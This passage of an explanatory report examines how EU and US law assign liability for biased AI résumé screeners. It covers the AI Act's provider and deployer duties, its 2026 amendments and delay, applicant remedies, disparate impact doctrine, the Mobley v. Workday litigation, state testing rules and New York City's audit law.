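Under Article 25, an employer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Moving the cutoff within a range the vendor planned for would probably not count as a substantial modification, but fine-tuning the screener on the employer's own hiring decisions might. An employer that has its recruiters paste résumés into a general chatbot has probably changed the chatbot's purpose, and would then have the same duties as a vendor.

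The original provider must help the new one. Amendments in 2026 specified that this help includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. They also added fines for failing to cooperate. For large companies, these can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

However, a provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement resembles the disclaimer that Gebru and colleagues opposed while legislators were drafting the Act. An employer that ignored the chatbot maker's warning could have all of a vendor's duties and no right under Article 25 to the maker's help.

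### Employers may use sensitive data to find bias

An employer can compare selection rates by ethnicity only if it knows its applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The original Act contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed the data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other systems and models.

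Legislators gave the reason in recital 9 of the regulation's preamble, writing that harmful biases "could also result from the actions of the deployers". The employer may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must secure the data, restrict access, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It may not give other parties access.

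Sex and age are not among the protected categories, so an employer doesn't need to rely on Article 4a to compare men with women. Before collecting data on ethnicity, the employer would have to explain why paired tests with invented résumés aren't enough. It could answer that those tests don't cover its real applicants.

The ban on access by others is a bigger obstacle, because it seems to prevent small employers from sending individual ethnicity records to a vendor that could pool them. The employers might be able to share anonymous totals instead. The deletion rule could also make it harder to rerun old applications after an update and compare the results by group.

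Article 4a explicitly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias, so an employer can decline to collect the data and never learn about a gap. But *The AI Omnibus*, a summary by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch of a joint analysis by several European organisations, warns that the exception could make the use of sensitive data in AI seem normal. The strict conditions partly address that concern. The lack of a duty is probably the greater weakness for finding bias, since an employer has little incentive to gather evidence against itself.

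### The case for and against the delay

The same regulation postponed the rules for hiring and other listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators argued that keeping the original dates would have made compliance much more expensive, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

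The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. But Caroli pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies can show compliance without standards, whereas the law needs national authorities to enforce it. She considered the member states' delays the more important cause.

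AlgorithmWatch and its partners object that the delay leaves people without protection from systems already in use. They also fear that companies will treat every new law as open to renegotiation before it applies. Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much, but she also criticizes the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), she argues that the extra time leaves the Act's design problems unsolved and that vendors may still be waiting for standards when it runs out.

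Delay is easiest to justify for the vendor's technical duties, because a vendor reasonably wants to know what evidence regulators will accept. It is much harder to justify for the employer's duty to tell applicants about the screener, which hardly requires a technical standard. Legislators could have kept the original date for duties like that.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities and their providers must comply by August 2030. A vendor that launches a screener in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers without complying. It might hesitate to correct a bias if the correction would count as a significant change and end the exemption.

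### What a rejected applicant can do

If a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affected an applicant, Article 86 gives her the right to a clear explanation from the employer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge discriminatory decisions without such information. But the explanation covers only the applicant's own case, so it may not reveal a pattern across groups.

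It is also unclear whether she can use this right yet. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026, and the July regulation didn't expressly change that. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

The applicant already has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people, and lets them ask for human review and meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. An employer may therefore be unable to avoid these rules by having a recruiter approve whatever the screener recommends. The applicant can claim compensation for damage caused by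 a breach, but must prove the damage.

Equality law offers the most direct claim for discrimination. EU directives prohibit discrimination in hiring on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate impact, unless the employer shows that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that none occurred.

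Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that national courts could take into account the employer's complete refusal to disclose information. The 2026 amendments may help indirectly, because they let public equality bodies request a screener's documentation through the authority that supervises the screener.

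It is harder to make the vendor or developer pay. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, property damage and some loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability, so an applicant who lost an interview because of it would have no claim under the directive. A patient injured because transcription software invented a symptom might have one.

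The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to bring some claims over harm involving AI, and the Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a link between a company's fault and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. A job applicant who wants damages from a vendor or developer for discrimination therefore depends largely on national law, which varies between member states.

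## How does United States law divide liability?

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. Decades-old civil rights laws can make an employer liable for a résumé screener's results, even if the employer didn't build the screener or mean to discriminate. A federal court in California has ruled that applicants can also sue the vendor, though no court has yet found that the vendor's tools discriminate. Federal agencies no longer pursue cases based on unequal results alone, so enforcement now depends mainly on rejected applicants and the states.

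### Why an employer is liable for a tool it did not build

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than White ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. As JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts, the Court held that such requirements were illegal whatever the employer intended. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

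An applicant who sues must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparate impact on a protected group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) applied this test in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case on AI hiring tools. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and a business necessity. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude many women and is legal only if the employer can justify it. If the employer proves its defense, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

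With a résumé screener, the practice is the employer's use of the scores, so it doesn't matter who wrote the software. Not knowing that the scores were skewed is no defence either. The business necessity defence may be difficult because the employer would have to show that high-scoring applicants do the job better, and it hasn't seen how low-scoring applicants would have done. If the vendor had already tested another prompt that picked equally good candidates with a smaller gap between groups, that test could become evidence of a less discriminatory alternative.

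The law also limits how an employer can close a gap in selection rates. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden different cutoffs for different races or sexes on employment tests, so the employer has to change the screener for everyone.

Title VII applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, and the federal age discrimination law only to those with at least 20. The federal appeals court for California and other western states has held that individual supervisors are not liable under either law. A recruiter in those states who followed a biased ranking would therefore not owe damages under these laws, but her employer might.

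### Federal agencies have withdrawn, but the law remains

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC deleted its guidance on checking AI hiring tools for adverse impact. The agency had cited that guidance when it supported the applicant in *Mobley*.

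On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, went further and concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked it to consider the question. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the office objected that this reading allowed liability for disparate effects alone and pressured employers to make decisions based on race. The conclusion covers the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the 0.8 threshold.

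The objection about effects alone is open to question, because Title VII lets an employer keep a practice that the job requires. The concern about pressure is stronger. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' exam because hardly any minority candidates had scored high enough for promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to everyone. An employer therefore takes less legal risk by testing its screener on invented résumés and correcting it before launch than by discarding real applicants' scores afterwards.

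The memo changes less than its conclusion suggests. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the memo binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or new legislation. Applicants can still sue under Title VII (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*) and under state law. However, Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect legal challenges that use the memo's arguments. Applicants have also lost the help of the EEOC, which could demand an employer's records before anyone filed a lawsuit.

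Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. According to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the DOJ rejected the EEOC's requirements for validation studies, which check whether a selection test predicts job performance. But it would be risky for employers to stop testing, because an employer facing a private lawsuit would need such a study to prove business necessity.

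### Can an applicant sue the vendor?

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé lists Morehouse College, one of the historically Black colleges that Karvonen and Marks used in their experiment. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

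Mobley alleged that the tools had learned from biased data and used personality tests and assessments by pymetrics, the vendor whose records Bommasani and colleagues later analysed. He claimed discrimination by race, age and disability. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint's factual claims are true and decides only whether they plausibly support a case.

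The main dispute was whether federal law covers a software vendor. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and hadn't shown that Workday finds candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin ruled that a company can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview, even if software does the work.

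Lin tested the argument on a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy the tool don't know this, so they haven't intentionally discriminated. If the law didn't reach agents, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. She wrote that this was "the very gap" agency liability is meant to fill.

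Under Lin's 2024 order, a software company is not an employer's agent if its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. For example, if an employer sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not liable as the employer's agent. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but that does not show that Workday intended them.

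The court has not considered whether the developer of a general-purpose model is liable when a vendor builds the model into its product. The developer could argue that employers delegated screening to the vendor, and that it supplied only a component. An applicant could reply that the model, unlike a spreadsheet, evaluates the applicants. That reply would be stronger if a recruiter had pasted résumés directly into the developer's chatbot, though the developer could still say that it never agreed to screen anyone. Lin's reasoning supports suing a vendor much more clearly than suing a developer.

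### What a hundred rejections can prove

Lin accepted Mobley's record of rejections as enough, at that stage, to suggest a disparity. Figures from the case show why the record is striking and also why it isn't proof. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. If every application had the same independent chance of success, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be:

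(1 − 27/356)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.924¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

Bad luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain any one person's record of rejections. But applications don't have equal chances, because jobs differ in popularity and applicants differ in how well they fit. Even if every application had the same chance, about 400 of a million people who each made 100 applications would get no offers, and they would be among the most likely to sue. The record justifies looking at Workday's data but can't show that the software caused the rejections, or that race, age or disability affected them.

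### Where the vendor's AI ends and the employer's criteria begin

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite others to join his age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). A collective action includes only people who opt in. Applicants could join if they were 40 or over, had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, and had been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by its AI without being recommended. The AI's result also had to have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

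Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a person at the hiring company made the final decision.

The collective did not include people whom Workday's software screened using only criteria the employer had chosen. In that case Workday would be like the maker of the spreadsheet. For the résumé screener, this means the employer alone would be responsible for a rule it wrote to reject anyone without a nursing licence, but a score from the vendor's model would involve the vendor.

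The vendor and the employer can both contribute to a low selection rate ratio, since the vendor supplies the score and the employer sets the cutoff. Lin did not decide how to divide the blame, but she said Workday could argue later that employers' preferences had caused any disparity.

Members of the collective don't have to show that they would have got the job. They can seek an order to stop the practice if a discriminatory tool made them compete on unequal terms and they intend to apply through Workday again. Damages could depend on each person's qualifications. Workday also warned that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin answered that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to leave people uninformed. In July 2025 she extended the collective to people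 assessed by HiredScore, a set of AI features from a company that Workday bought in 2024.

### The vendor's tests stay secret

Applicants need data to prove a disparity, and they have had trouble getting it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Attorney–client privilege keeps such communications confidential. Beeler held that Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias.

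Beeler also held that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, so the plaintiffs couldn't get it from Workday. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it, and Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this. But she ordered Workday to produce workforce reports it had prepared for the federal government, because the company uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff.

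The ruling on privilege lets a vendor advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend running bias tests under lawyers' direction. A reasonable argument for the privilege is that a company might stop testing if it had to hand every bad result to its opponents. But the privilege could also keep the results from employers that buy the screener, who need them to decide whether to use it.

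### The 2026 rulings and the hearing in March 2027

Mobley and several new plaintiffs expanded the lawsuit to include discrimination against women and claims under California law. Lin ruled on a revised complaint in March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 mattered more. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin allowed the claims under California's employment law, even where the applicants and jobs were outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there.

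Lin also followed *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. Applicants therefore don't have to prove first that each employer broke the law. If a vendor is based in California, state law could apply to applicants across the country even if federal disparate impact law became weaker.

Lin also let one plaintiff continue with a disability claim. According to HR Dive, that plaintiff has asthma and survived cancer, and the complaint links her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Workday told Reuters that the allegations were false and that its technology considers only job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday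 Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

The age claim faces a separate legal risk because two federal appeals courts outside California have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the appeals court later sided with Workday, the federal age claims would probably fail, however strong the statistics were.

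In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve nationwide classes for their other claims. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that two companies had built the three disputed features with different data and that each customer configured them. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most people in the collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

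These are serious objections, though the lack of age data may partly reflect how hard it has been to get applicants' records. Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. It said the plaintiffs had reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But more than nine in ten applications through Workday end without an offer, so a list of rejections couldn't show whether the AI had lowered older applicants' chances by a few percentage points. To find out, someone would have to compare success rates by age at employers with and without the features.

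Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has ruled on whether the claims can proceed and who can join them, but no judge has found that Workday's tools discriminate. If she rejects the classes and breaks up the collective, applicants would have to sue one at a time, and few could afford their own statistical study.

### State rules mostly reward testing instead of requiring it

California's Civil Rights Council writes rules under the state's employment law, and its regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. They cover employers and the agents that carry out hiring functions for them. They don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether a company tested, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what it did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

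*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, describes newer laws in three other states, including Illinois and Connecticut. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in employment decisions when it has a discriminatory effect. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has prevented employers from defending themselves by saying that an automated tool made the decision. The state's human rights commission may take bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. From October 2027, employers there will also have to give fuller notices about the tools they use.

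Colorado's position is less settled. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Deployers would have had to assess each system every year, and companies that followed the rules would have had a presumption in their favour. The state postponed the act and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. Mills still describes the standard as reasonable care, but that was the 2024 act's standard, so a company should check the text of the replacement before relying on it.

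| Rule | Whom it binds | Is testing compulsory? | Does testing help in a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California regulations (2025) | Employers and agents such as vendors | No | Yes, and a lack of testing can count against a company |
| Illinois HB 3773 (2026) | Employers | No | The law gives no specific credit for it |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Employers | No | Possibly, at the commission's discretion |
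| Colorado AI Act (2024 version, since replaced) | Developers and deployers | Yes, yearly assessments by deployers | Yes, through a presumption of reasonable care |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (enforced since 2023) | Employers and employment agencies | Yes, a yearly independent audit | The law gives no protection from discrimination claims |

A reward works only if the company expects to do well. An employer that tests privately, under its lawyers' direction, could reveal a good result to get credit and keep a bad one confidential, although revealing part of the evidence may waive its privilege over the rest. California's rule deals with this better than Connecticut's, because a company that shows no tests may look careless. But in both states, outsiders learn nothing until there is a dispute, and most applicants don't have enough evidence to start one.

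A duty to publish test results or file them with a regulator would make them harder to hide. Beeler treated Workday's tests as privileged partly because the company had not submitted the data to a regulator.

### New York City shows the limits of compulsory audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce on 5 July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool in advance. The auditor calculates selection rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also does not cover age or disability, so it would not have required an audit for the bias that the age collective alleges.

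If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, whatever cutoff the employer uses. This can make a screener look fairer than it is. In the earlier example with normal curves, group A scored 0.1 standard deviations higher on average. If the groups are equally large, the audited ratio is:

48.0% ÷ 52.0% ≈ 0.92

An employer that passed only the top 1% of group A would have a real ratio of 0.76. It could post the audit and comply with the rule even though its screener's ratio was below 0.8.

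A more basic problem is that the employer decides whether the law applies. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. To meet that standard under the city's rules, the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or override conclusions reached by other means. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, and nobody outside the company can check. The employer could also believe this and be wrong, given how closely the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed the AI.

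Early research suggested that few employers considered themselves covered, or that many ignored the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found only 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. An employer with nothing posted might have used no such tool, decided that its tool was exempt, or broken the law. Because the researchers couldn't tell which, they couldn't calculate how many employers complied. They searched soon after the law began, so their results don't show how many audits are online today.

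The city had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Mills reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of employers' posted audits. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department has agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

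The fines are high enough to matter if the city imposes them. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. The maximum for using an unaudited tool for a year is therefore:

$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500

With a 1% chance of getting caught, though, the expected fine is less than $5,500. An employer has to weigh that against the cost of the audit and the risk that a rejected applicant's lawyer will use a poor published ratio as evidence. An employer that suspects its tool is biased has the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may come from the tools least likely to be biased.

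Better enforcement would help, but a narrow exemption that employers apply to themselves would still be hard to police. Connecticut's definition is somewhat broader, covering tools whose output is a "substantial factor" that "meaningfully alters" an employment decision, but it also leaves employers to judge first whether their tools are covered. New York could instead require an audit of any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight recruiters say they give it. It could also require vendors to tell the city which employers have turned on these features, which Workday can see for its own customers. An employer on the list with no posted audit would then have to explain why.
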